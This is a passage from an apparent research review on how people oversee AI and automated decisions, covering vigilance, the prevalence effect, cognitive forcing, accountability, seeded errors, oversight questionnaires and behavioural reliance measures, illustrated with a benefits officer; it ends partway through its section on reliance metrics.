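Psychologists use "vigilance" more narrowly than this account of oversight does. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, which covers little more than noticing. The review traces the research to Norman Mackworth, whom the British commissioned in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

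Theories of the vigilance decrement differ on whether the task demands too much or too little. According to overload theories, watching closely for something hard to see uses up a limited mental resource. According to underload theories, monotony lets the mind wander. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that people find such tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, which early underload theories had trouble explaining. Both kinds of theory have experimental support. One study found no decrement at an intermediate level of demand, but later work has not always reproduced this result.

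A third view is that people continually weigh the value of watching against that of whatever else they could be doing. This fits the benefits officer well, because she has seen nothing wrong on her screen all morning and her telephone is ringing. It would also explain why rewards help in the experiments, though only briefly.

The vigilance decrement may matter less in the officer's job than in Mackworth's laboratory. Some researchers think it comes from forcing people to keep watch, and Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time. But drivers of automated cars do get worse at detecting critical events. The officer is better placed than a driver because she makes separate decisions and can pause between them. Rest breaks and control over the pace of work both help in experiments, and an office can provide them at little cost.

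### Why rare errors slip past

Rare targets are easier to miss, even for people who have just started a task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

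People miss rare problems partly out of habit. After many cases with nothing wrong, they answer "nothing here" faster and stop searching too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets present in 10 and in 50 per cent of trials, and attributed misses of the rarer targets mainly to drifting attention. People also seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed fewer positives as positives became more common, but raised more false alarms.

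Adding reviewers usually helped in that study, but not when individuals missed more than half of the positives. For example, if three people each independently miss 60 per cent of errors, a majority vote among them misses about 65 per cent.

A more accurate system is harder to oversee, even when reviewers stay motivated, because its errors are rarer. The size of this effect may differ between reading a benefits file and scanning an X-ray.

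### Cognitive forcing and judging first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think as they decide. Medicine and aviation use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In one version, the overseer judges the case before she sees the system's output, so that the output cannot anchor her judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's advice on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice first.

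When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion immediately took its advice on which ingredient to remove in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent under cognitive forcing. They chose the right ingredient in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent under forcing. People without AI chose correctly in 49 per cent of cases, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

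Forcing did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong advice on the full decision, which included the replacement. It also did not improve results across all cases, which suggests that participants benefited slightly less from the AI when it was right. That tradeoff is worthwhile only where following a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a simple delay.

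Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who most liked and trusted their system tended to do worst when it was wrong. An office that chose software by staff satisfaction could therefore choose a worse design. The forcing designs significantly improved the full decision only for people who enjoy demanding thought, although they improved the choice of ingredient both for these people and for those who enjoy it less.

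For an officer with 200 cases, a 30-second wait on each would add 100 minutes to the day. Judging each case first could add far more, since she would have to do the whole task herself before the system saved her any work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can also increase mental load and reduce performance.

### Explanations and confidence displays

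An explanation is supposed to help the overseer make the comparison by exposing faulty reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely read explanations closely enough for that. Their experiment cannot show what explanations add, because everyone who saw the AI's advice could also see an explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2023 work by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting incorrect suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to accept them. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues obtained a better result, so the effect is not always bad.

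Giving reviewers more to read can make errors harder to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents. Participants given a long list of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Saving time is useful, but the extra confidence could do harm if it leads people to stop looking for errors. An explanation probably helps the benefits officer most when it names a record she can open, such as a payroll entry with its date.

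Confidence displays are meant to help the overseer notice errors by showing which outputs have low confidence scores. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Such a display takes almost no effort to read, but it cannot flag an error in a high-confidence output.

### Warnings and accountability

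Being answerable for a decision could strengthen an overseer's motive to check it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka's team in which participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they had to answer for a separate tracking task.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found no such benefit in hiring. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' pages. One group received basic instructions. Another learned that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A third learned that data-protection law made them responsible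 for the choice and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The notice of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, but the warning about errors had some effect. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. However, the warned group spent less time on the main applicant pages (121 seconds, compared with 234), so Kupfer and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a tendency towards more checking on every measure.

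Neither message significantly improved the choices. All groups already picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The warning did, however, lead people to rate their own decisions more highly.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people do better when they must answer for how they decide than for the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which answering for accuracy helped. A likelier explanation may be that participants in a laboratory already expect the researchers to judge them, so telling them they are accountable adds little.

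Accountability can also encourage passive acceptance. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after every override may accept an output she believes is wrong. An office could reduce this risk by also asking for reasons for a sample of acceptances, though these would take time to write and read.

### Seeded errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an office could mix cases with known faults, called seeded errors, in with the real ones. The overseer would then find faults more often, and the office could tell her quickly when she missed one.

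Attempts to help people find rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a study of a similar method, describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn.

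Any boost to attention may fade quickly. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that an occasional planted error would not keep people alert for long.

Planting errors frequently adds a lot of work. If a benefits system errs in one case in 200, the office using it would need to plant about 11 errors for every 100 real cases to make one in ten of the cases under review wrong. To make half of them wrong, it would need to plant 99, which nearly doubles the work. The office would also have to make sure no planted error stopped a real payment.

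### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to slow an overseer's acceptance of an output. A reflection machine prompts the overseer with questions, such as why the system made this recommendation, what else could explain the facts and what the system may have overlooked. In medicine, it might draw attention to inconsistent data or an unusual patient. A defeater is a signal that the output may be unreliable, which requires the overseer to look at other evidence before deciding.

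Both address the strong form of automation bias, in which the overseer already knows about the contrary evidence. If asked about the employer's letter, the officer would at least have to state why she was setting it aside. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that an overseer with only seconds to decide cannot use a reflection machine. They think people are unlikely to defer to one, because it asks questions rather than supplying answers.

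Their case is mainly conceptual, and two problems seem likely in practice. An officer who answers the same questions 200 times a day may start answering them without thinking. And if defeaters (reasons to doubt a decision) usually appear when something is wrong, an officer who sees none may take that as another reason not to check.

### Three months of oversight work

Most of these tools address a single decision, but overseers have to keep reviewing decisions for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week in addition to teaching.

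The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They disliked the repetition, felt cut off from the students and did not know whether their comments changed anything. The team changed the assistant only once in response to the comments.

In week nine, Faas and colleagues changed the interface and adjusted the assistant in response to the tutors' comments. Tutors valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a shared page for discussing cases with one another. They benefited less consistently from being able to save conversations for later, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. They remained unsure whether their work mattered.

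Tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what counted as bad behaviour by the assistant. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but someone with authority has to set it. Without a standard, even an overseer who has read carefully cannot decide.

The study covers eight people, who had only about three weeks with the new interface. It examined what the work was like for the tutors, not how many errors they caught. A better experience could conflict with catching errors, because a filter that lets people pick the most interesting conversations makes the job more bearable, but those conversations may not be the riskiest.

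### Checking in proportion to risk

Active vigilance does not require an overseer to check every decision. Checking them all would repeat the machine's work, and there would be little point in having the machine.

Leaving aside mistaken overrides, a check is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking a wrong output leads to a correction, *H* is the harm this prevents and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment does £2,000 of harm, 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, and the officer corrects four in five of the errors she checks for. Each check is then worth £80, far more than the cost of ten minutes of her time. If the harm were £20, the check would be worth 80 pence and she should skip it.

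How well people check decisions matters as much as how often they check. If one decision in 200 is wrong and each error costs £2,000, a check that catches 80 per cent of errors is worth £8. A check that catches only 39 per cent, as in the programming experiment, is worth £3.90. If each check costs £5, the better checker should review the file and the weaker one should get some training first.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they already adjusted how closely they checked its work according to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described examining a system's work at first, then letting it work on its own once it seemed to do a good job. These are self-reports, and some interviewees admitted that they noticed a lapse only after something had gone wrong.

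Only some of these habits follow the rule. High stakes are a good reason to check. Lack of time makes checking harder, but the claimant stands to lose just as much on a busy day. Past success is a good reason to relax only if the overseer looked closely enough to notice any failures. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), underestimating the error rate led a reviewer to check less, although the reviewer was an AI model and people may behave differently. The model reviewed drafts, 30 per cent of which contained an error. When the researchers told it that the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft.

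The same work gives a reason to check many cases lightly rather than a few thoroughly. The AI reviewer caught 32 per cent of planted errors with one lookup, about twice what a random lookup would have caught, and all of them with nine. If errors are equally likely in every draft, one lookup in each of nine drafts would catch nearly three times as many errors as nine lookups in one draft. An officer who gets similar results from her first glance at a file should quickly check the part of each file most likely to be wrong, and read in full only where that check raises a doubt or the stakes are high.

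Software can help choose which cases a person reviews. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the machine's answer is used, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this has made joint decisions more accurate. But as with the policy that Agarwal and colleagues tested, nobody reviews the cases in which the machine is confident but wrong.

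Fully checking a random sample of those cases would show how common such errors are. If the officer checked 200 of them and found no errors, the office could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1.5 per cent, provided that she recognises every error. Few reviewers do, so the office should add some cases with known errors to the sample to find out how many she misses.

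## Measuring the responses by questionnaire

An office could use a questionnaire to ask its officers whether they check the system's proposals. This takes a few minutes and needs no planted errors, and psychologists have written many questionnaires for people who work with automation. However, no validated questionnaire appears to cover the whole range from loafing through vigilance to opposition, and researchers have compared few of the existing ones with what people do.

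### How researchers build a scale

Trust, complacency and vigilance are constructs, qualities that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists measure a construct by combining the answers to a set of questionnaire items into a score. They call the set of items a scale, which is confusing here because the scale from loafing to opposition has no questionnaire items.

Researchers begin by defining the construct they want to measure, then write more items than they need and have other people review them. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, followed these steps for a questionnaire on how far people check AI output and think about it. They adapted 90 items from older questionnaires on critical thinking, and three senior members of the team cut the list to 30. Over four rounds, 24 students and recent graduates tried to match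 each item to the quality it was supposed to measure. The team reworded items that these judges mismatched and dropped three that still failed in the last round.

A sample of people then answers the remaining items, usually on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to look for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, assuming that each group has a common cause, or factor. The analysis also shows which items fit no group or fit several. Lau and colleagues used answers from 270 people to cut their list to 13 items in three groups.

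An exploratory analysis can pick up accidents of one sample, so researchers should test the result on different people. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they decide beforehand which items belong to which factor and measure how closely that arrangement reproduces the correlations in new data. One index of fit, the CFI, has a maximum of 1, and researchers conventionally accept values of at least 0.90 and prefer at least 0.95. Another index, the RMSEA, is lower when the fit is better, and 0.06 or less counts as good. Lau and colleagues recruited another 376 people for this step.

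Reliability is the consistency of the scores. Researchers most often report Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people answer the items of a scale consistently. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five items with an average correlation of 0.4 give 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Twelve items with the same average correlation give 0.89, so a questionnaire can have a high alpha just because it is long. Alpha also doesn't measure whether scores are stable over time. To test that, researchers have the same people answer again later, as Lau and colleagues did after one week and after two.

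A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers therefore look for convergent validity, meaning that scores correlate with measures of related constructs, and discriminant validity, meaning that they do not correlate too closely with measures of distinct constructs. If a vigilance questionnaire correlated at 0.9 with a conscientiousness questionnaire, an office would learn almost nothing new from it. Criterion validity, which matters most to the office, means that scores predict an outcome outside the questionnaire, such as how many faulty proposals an officer catches.

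To compare groups, researchers also need measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way in each group. Suppose caseworkers take "I check the system's output" to mean opening the claimant's file, while their managers take it to mean glancing at a summary. The two groups could then get the same score even though the caseworkers check more thoroughly. Researchers test for invariance by fitting the same factor model to both groups and adding requirements one at a time. First, each item must reflect its factor equally strongly in both groups. Next, people at the same level of the construct must give the same average answer in both groups. Finally, the leftover variation must be equal. If the CFI drops by no more than 0.01 at each step, researchers usually treat the scale as invariant. Lau and colleagues compared men with women, and the CFI never changed by more than 0.002.

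### A complacency scale, step by step

*MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework for studying human factors in cybersecurity, lists two questionnaires on complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published one in 1993, and Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published a ten-item revision in 2019. Both measure complacency potential, a person's readiness to rely on a system without watching it closely.

Merritt's team thought the 1993 items mostly measured trust. Researchers had since come to see complacency as attention moving away from the automated task, so the new items describe busy people deciding what to hand over and what to watch. Merritt, a specialist in trust in automation, wrote most of them and stopped when further items became repetitive. The team does not describe an outside review like the one Lau and colleagues ran, and it kept all ten items.

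The team paid 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 50 cents each to answer. It removed 25 whose answers looked careless or extreme, and split the remaining 475 at random. The exploratory analysis of one half found two groups of five items. The workload items concern using automation to lighten a heavy load, and the monitoring items concern whether watching the automation is worth the trouble. In the other half, this two-factor model had an acceptable but not good fit, with a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.08. A single-factor model fitted far worse.

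The five monitoring items have an average correlation of 0.40 and an alpha of 0.77, as in the example above. The workload items have an alpha of 0.84. The published correlations imply an alpha of about 0.76 for all ten items together, even though scores on the two groups correlate at only 0.14. A researcher who looked only at alpha could therefore have found it acceptable and combined two nearly unrelated attitudes into one score. The difference matters in a benefits office because an officer may be glad to let the system compare payroll records and still open every file.

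Monitoring scores also correlated only weakly with a general tendency to trust machines (0.16, compared with 0.56 for the workload items and 0.54 for the 1993 scale).

To test criterion validity, the team asked the same people how often they would monitor automation when very busy in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. People with more complacent monitoring scores said they would monitor less, with a correlation of −0.38, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences between people. The workload items and the 1993 scale barely predicted their answers. The abstract gives the correlation as −0.42, but this is a regression coefficient. One sentence in the results also reverses the direction by describing high scorers as less complacent, so anyone reusing the scale should check whether high scores mean more or less complacency.

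Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about behaviour. Someone who has just agreed that monitoring is a waste of time will probably say a minute later that she would not do much of it. Merritt's team recommends tracking people's eye movements or timing how quickly they notice failures, and testing professionals in safety-critical jobs. Most respondents knew automation from low-stakes products such as in-car navigation.

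The 1993 scale did worse on nearly every measure. Its developers wrote 100 items, had four readers cut them to 16, and found four factors in the answers of 139 people, with alphas from 0.82 to 0.95. Some items concern video recorders and library card catalogues. In the 2019 sample, the four-factor model had a CFI of 0.71, and three of the four factors had alphas below 0.4. The test was slightly unfair because the original paper printed only 12 of the 16 items and Merritt's team could not obtain the others. Many researchers had added all the items into a single total, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly.

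Newer scales can also fail in a new sample. In *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues gave two validated questionnaires to 122 people in the United States. They could not reproduce the structure of the first, a popular AI literacy scale, and discarded it. Of its 66 pairs of items, 47 were only weakly correlated. The second, a scale of trust in computers, showed three factors instead of its original four. The sample is small for factor analysis, so chance may explain some of this, but an office that borrows a questionnaire should still test it on its own staff.

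### Trust in a particular system

The Trust in Automation Scale dates from 2000. Its 12 items include statements that the system is dependable, that it is deceptive and that the user is wary of it. It is the most widely used questionnaire of its kind, but it had little validation until 2025, when McGrath, Lack and colleagues tested it thoroughly in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

In two studies, each with 270 people in the United States, participants read about a past experience with an AI product, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans, and then rated their trust in it. In one study the product had performed well or badly, and in the other it had treated the user fairly or unfairly. Trust was much higher after the good experiences for every product. For example, average trust was 5.0 out of 7 for a phone-plan assistant that had given good advice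 and 3.4 for one that had given bad advice.

Scores on the scale therefore depend on how good the system is, which is useful for studying calibration. A low score is not necessarily a fault in the person, since low trust in a bad system is good judgement.

Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system. With trust included, the statistical models explained at least 70 per cent of the differences in these intentions. However, the single item "I can trust the system" correlated so highly with intentions (0.81 to 0.92) that people may have seen little difference between trusting a recommendation and being willing to follow it. Nobody in these studies used a real system, so the studies give no evidence that people who trust a system more check it less.

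McGrath and colleagues found two related factors in the scale, with five items on distrust and seven on trust, as two earlier teams had. The scale's developers had assumed that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension. The two-factor model had a good CFI of 0.96 but a mediocre RMSEA of 0.09. People may be able to trust a system and be wary of it at once, which would make it hard to order responses along a single line from trust to distrust. But all five distrust items are negative statements, so the two factors may instead reflect a difference in how people answer negative and positive statements. These studies can't separate the two explanations.

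McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version for researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly during a task. It covers confidence, reliability and trust, and has an alpha of 0.97. With only three items, an alpha that high requires an average correlation between items above 0.9, so the items measure nearly the same thing. The short version predicted intentions about as well as the full one, but it omits the items on honesty and fairness.

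In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), maritime professionals completed 11 of the scale's 12 items after two collision-avoidance scenarios, with alphas of 0.91 and 0.94. Older and more experienced participants did not trust the automation less. The consistency of the answers is encouraging, but it alone does not make trust a measure of how well someone oversees a system.

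### Attitudes to algorithms and handing over thought

Beliefs about algorithms in general may predict opposition better than trust in one product does. In *Development and validation of the Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale*, Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) developed a questionnaire on algorithmic decision-making over three studies. They found that laypeople's attitudes are ambivalent and depend on whether they believe such systems are objective, ethical and good at the task.

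Ambivalence makes an overall score hard to interpret. An officer might consider the benefits system accurate and impartial but think it wrong for a computer to stop anyone's rent payments. Her average score across the three beliefs would be mildly favourable, although she might reject every proposal. A colleague might dislike algorithms just as much but still use them conscientiously because it is part of the job. The questionnaire could help explain why people oppose a system, but an office would need other evidence to find out whether they reject its good proposals.

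The cognitive outsourcing scale concerns people who hand their thinking over to AI. For *Mastering delegation to artificial intelligence creative tools*, Tao, Zhang and Liu (2024) interviewed ten experienced users and wrote 30 items under five headings: unreliability, gullibility, irrationality, dependency and cognitive autonomy. Gullibility, which includes how far people accept wrong information and whether they verify it, is close to passive acceptance.

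The validation is poor. Tao and colleagues ran the exploratory and confirmatory analyses on the same 279 people, so the second analysis could not show whether the five factors would appear in other people. The CFI was 0.829, well below the usual minimum, though they call the fit acceptable. They also report 0.916 for a related index, the TLI, which cannot exceed the CFI when both describe the same imperfectly fitting model, so at least one figure must be wrong. Some pairs of items correlated perfectly, and they did not compare the scores with people's behavior. The interviews may still be a good source of items for a better questionnaire.

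### Questionnaires about checking

The 13 items that Lau and colleagues kept come closest to measuring active vigilance. Five concern verification, such as looking at sources before relying on AI content. Four concern the motivation to understand how AI produces its answers, and four concern reflection on AI's effects on society and the environment.

The scores correlated at 0.70 with a general disposition to think critically, which is good convergent evidence, and at −0.01 with a measure of dependence on generative AI. Lau and colleagues rightly count the lack of a link with dependence as discriminant evidence. It also suggests that checking AI and depending on it may not be opposites, since a person can do a lot of both. Contrary to prediction, people with higher scores did no better on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Lau and colleagues attribute this to the puzzles, which many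 online participants have seen before.

The best evidence comes from their sixth study, which included a fact-checking task that used ChatGPT. People with higher scores checked more often and in more ways, and judged more accurately whether claims were true. Few other questionnaires on using AI have been compared with performance on a task where the AI may be wrong.

An overseer's total score could still mislead her office because it is the average of the three parts. Someone who scores 2 for verification and 5 for each of the others gets 4.0, as does someone who scores 5 for verification and 3.5 for each of the others, but the office would much rather have the second person checking its claims. The verification items also give higher scores for more checking, whatever the stakes, so an officer who opens every file gets full marks on them even where checking wastes her time.

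Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving*, measured both passive and active responses with one questionnaire. Students answered it about a group project they had just done. Exploratory analysis of 800 responses found four patterns of use: reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative. Confirmatory analyses of 730 more responses from the same project and 1,173 from another showed adequate fit, and the overall alpha was 0.84.

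Thoughtless use includes pasting AI output into a solution without major changes, which resembles loafing. Reflective use includes reading responses critically, and cautious use includes spotting errors and sometimes discarding the output. No part of the questionnaire measures opposition, since a student who discards a bad answer is exercising judgement. Hou and colleagues checked the answers of high-scoring groups against their chat histories, which most developers of such questionnaires do not do. They acknowledge that the items may not capture cautious use well and that their students were high performers.

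Reflective and thoughtless use were both higher when students designed a 3D maze than when they drafted a policy, so they are not opposite ends of a single scale. Students probably read some outputs critically and pasted in others, much as an officer might study the self-employed claims and approve the rest without checking them. A questionnaire therefore needs separate scores for these responses, and probably for different kinds of case.

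### Self-ratings and performance

All these questionnaires depend on people describing themselves accurately. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which the same people rated their own knowledge of AI and took an objective test of it. Across 2,765 people, the correlation between the two was 0.055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The figure is imprecise, because all three studies came from one research programme and one supplied 77 per cent of the weight. But the error would have to be large for self-ratings to be a substitute for the test.

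People may report their habits more accurately than their knowledge, and the fact-checking result of Lau and colleagues suggests that some do. But in the circuit-board experiment, people who worked after the robot reported trying hard and still missed more defects. People cannot report a loss of attention that they do not notice.

Verí also argues for measuring trust and reliance separately from dependency, a harmful pattern of use. None of the instruments in that review covers everything an overseer of AI agents would need to do, such as limiting an agent's permissions, noticing that new evidence has made an approved plan outdated, or asking for proof that a task is finished. The review did not search every database, so it may have missed some instruments.

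### The missing scale from loafing to opposition

| Questionnaire | Passive acceptance | Vigilance | Opposition | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised complacency potential | Reluctance to monitor | No | No | Online workers |
| Trust in Automation | Trust only | No | Distrust only | US adults online, maritime professionals |
| Attitudes Toward Algorithmic Decision-Making | No | No | Beliefs only | Laypeople |
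| Cognitive outsourcing | Gullibility and dependency | Some items on verifying | No | Users of AI forums and WeChat |
| Critical thinking in AI use | No | Checking, whatever the risk | No | US adults online |
| Reliance behaviours | Thoughtless use | Reflective and cautious use | No | Undergraduates |

Nobody appears to have published a validated questionnaire that covers all three responses, or to have validated one of these on public officials. Combining existing questionnaires would not fill the gap, because they measure attitude and effort separately, and neither a high score for trust nor a low score for verification shows whether an officer would reject a sound proposal.

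A single score from loafing to opposition would also fail, because it could give a vigilant officer and a careless one the same result. Suppose a questionnaire had five items on accepting proposals unread and five on rejecting them unread, with the rejection items scored in reverse. A vigilant officer strongly disagrees with all ten, so she gets 1 on each acceptance item and 5 on each rejection item, an average of 3. A colleague who accepts every proposal against young men and rejects every proposal against pensioners, without reading any of them, might strongly agree with all ten and also average 3. Developers would need at least three separate scores, for loafing, opposition and vigilance. The vigilance items would have to describe what vigilant people do, because disagreeing with the other items is not enough to show vigilance.

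The items would also have to mention risk and quality. "I look more closely at the kinds of case where the system has been wrong" fits active vigilance better than "I always check". For opposition, an item might read "I would reject its proposals even if it made fewer mistakes than my colleagues". The questions should be about a named system, because the same person may loaf with one system and oppose another. Officers should answer them soon after a batch of cases, as Hou's students did after a project. Caseworkers should review the wording, and outside judges should be able to sort the items into the three responses.

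Lau and colleagues follow a guideline of at least ten respondents per item for the exploratory analysis, so testing 30 items would require at least 300 officials. A confirmatory sample as large as theirs would bring the total to nearly 700. These officials should come from many offices, since colleagues who share a system and a manager will tend to give similar answers. The developers would also have to test invariance, meaning whether the questionnaire measures the same thing across offices, professions and languages, before comparing the vigilance of different agencies' staff.

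Testing criterion validity would require a record of which errors the same officials caught, and that record would be unreliable too. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation between vigilance and catching errors were 0.5, and the reliabilities were 0.77 for the questionnaire and 0.5 for the record, the observed correlation would be about 0.31. Researchers would need about 80 officials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and many more to find out whether the questionnaire predicts anything that trust or experience does not.

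A questionnaire that passed these tests in an anonymous study might still fail in a staff appraisal, because an officer who knows that her manager will see her answers has a reason to say she opens the files even if she doesn't.

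## Measuring the responses by behaviour

An office that doubts what its officers say about themselves can examine their behaviour. It can already use its log to count how often each officer overrides the system. Other measures need a record of what an officer thought before seeing the proposal, or knowledge of which proposals were wrong, and few offices have either.

| Measure | Formula | What the office must know |
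|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Decisions that match the output ÷ all decisions | Outputs and final decisions |
| Override rate | 1 − agreement rate | Outputs and final decisions |
| Switch rate | Switches to the system's answer ÷ cases where she first disagreed with it | Her first judgement as well |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Her first estimate as well |
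| Correct reliance | Switches to a correct output ÷ cases where she was first wrong and the output was right | Her first judgement and the right answer |
| Correct self-reliance | Correct first judgements kept ÷ cases where she was first right and the output was wrong | Her first judgement and the right answer |
| Hit rate | Wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs | The right answer |
| False alarm rate | Correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs | The right answer |

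### Agreement, overrides and switching

The override rate is easy to calculate and shows whether an officer ever departs from the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes indicators for people who review AI work in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair only once the operator has handled enough cases. If a system errs once in 200 cases, there is a 61 per cent chance that an officer who has handled 100 has met no errors (0.995 to the power of 100).

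A high agreement rate does not show that an officer relies on the system, because she may have reached the same answer herself. Researchers therefore often use a method from older work on human advice, in which a person decides, sees the advice and decides again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the judge-advisor framework. Suppose an officer at first disagrees with the system in 40 of 200 cases and switches to its answer in 30 of them. A colleague disagrees in 12 of 200 and switches in 2. Both end up agreeing with the system in 95 per cent of cases, but the first officer's switch rate is 75 per cent and her colleague's is 17 per cent.

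The switch rate does not show whether either of them was right to switch. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates. Raees and Papangelis class both as measures of reliance alone, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

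### Weight of advice

For decisions about amounts, researchers can measure how far a person moves. If the officer first thinks a claimant owes £400, the system proposes £600 and she settles on £500, her weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice and 1 that she adopted it completely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used the measure because a final answer close to the model's can follow either a large change of mind or none. (Raees and Papangelis print the formula upside down in their appendix, so anyone reusing it should copy it from elsewhere.)

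*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, the figure was about 54 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues describe moving halfway as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. That rule suits an adviser about as accurate as oneself, but an officer who moved only halfway towards a far more accurate system would be underusing it.

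*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the officer first says £595, the system says £600 and she settles on £585, her weight of advice is −2, although she changed her answer by only £10. If her first estimate equals the advice, the ratio is undefined. Many researchers replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which can hide the strongest reactions.

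Averages can also mislead. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, people who changed their portfolios had an average weight of 0.51. Including the 77 who changed nothing lowers it to 0.41. An average of 0.41 could also arise if everyone moved two-fifths of the way towards the advice, or if two in five adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. An office would want to treat those groups of staff very differently.

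### Correct reliance and correct self-reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two separate rates, which other researchers abbreviate as RAIR and RSR. The first, correct reliance, is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. The second, correct self-reliance, is how often people kept their own answer when they had started out right and the AI was wrong.

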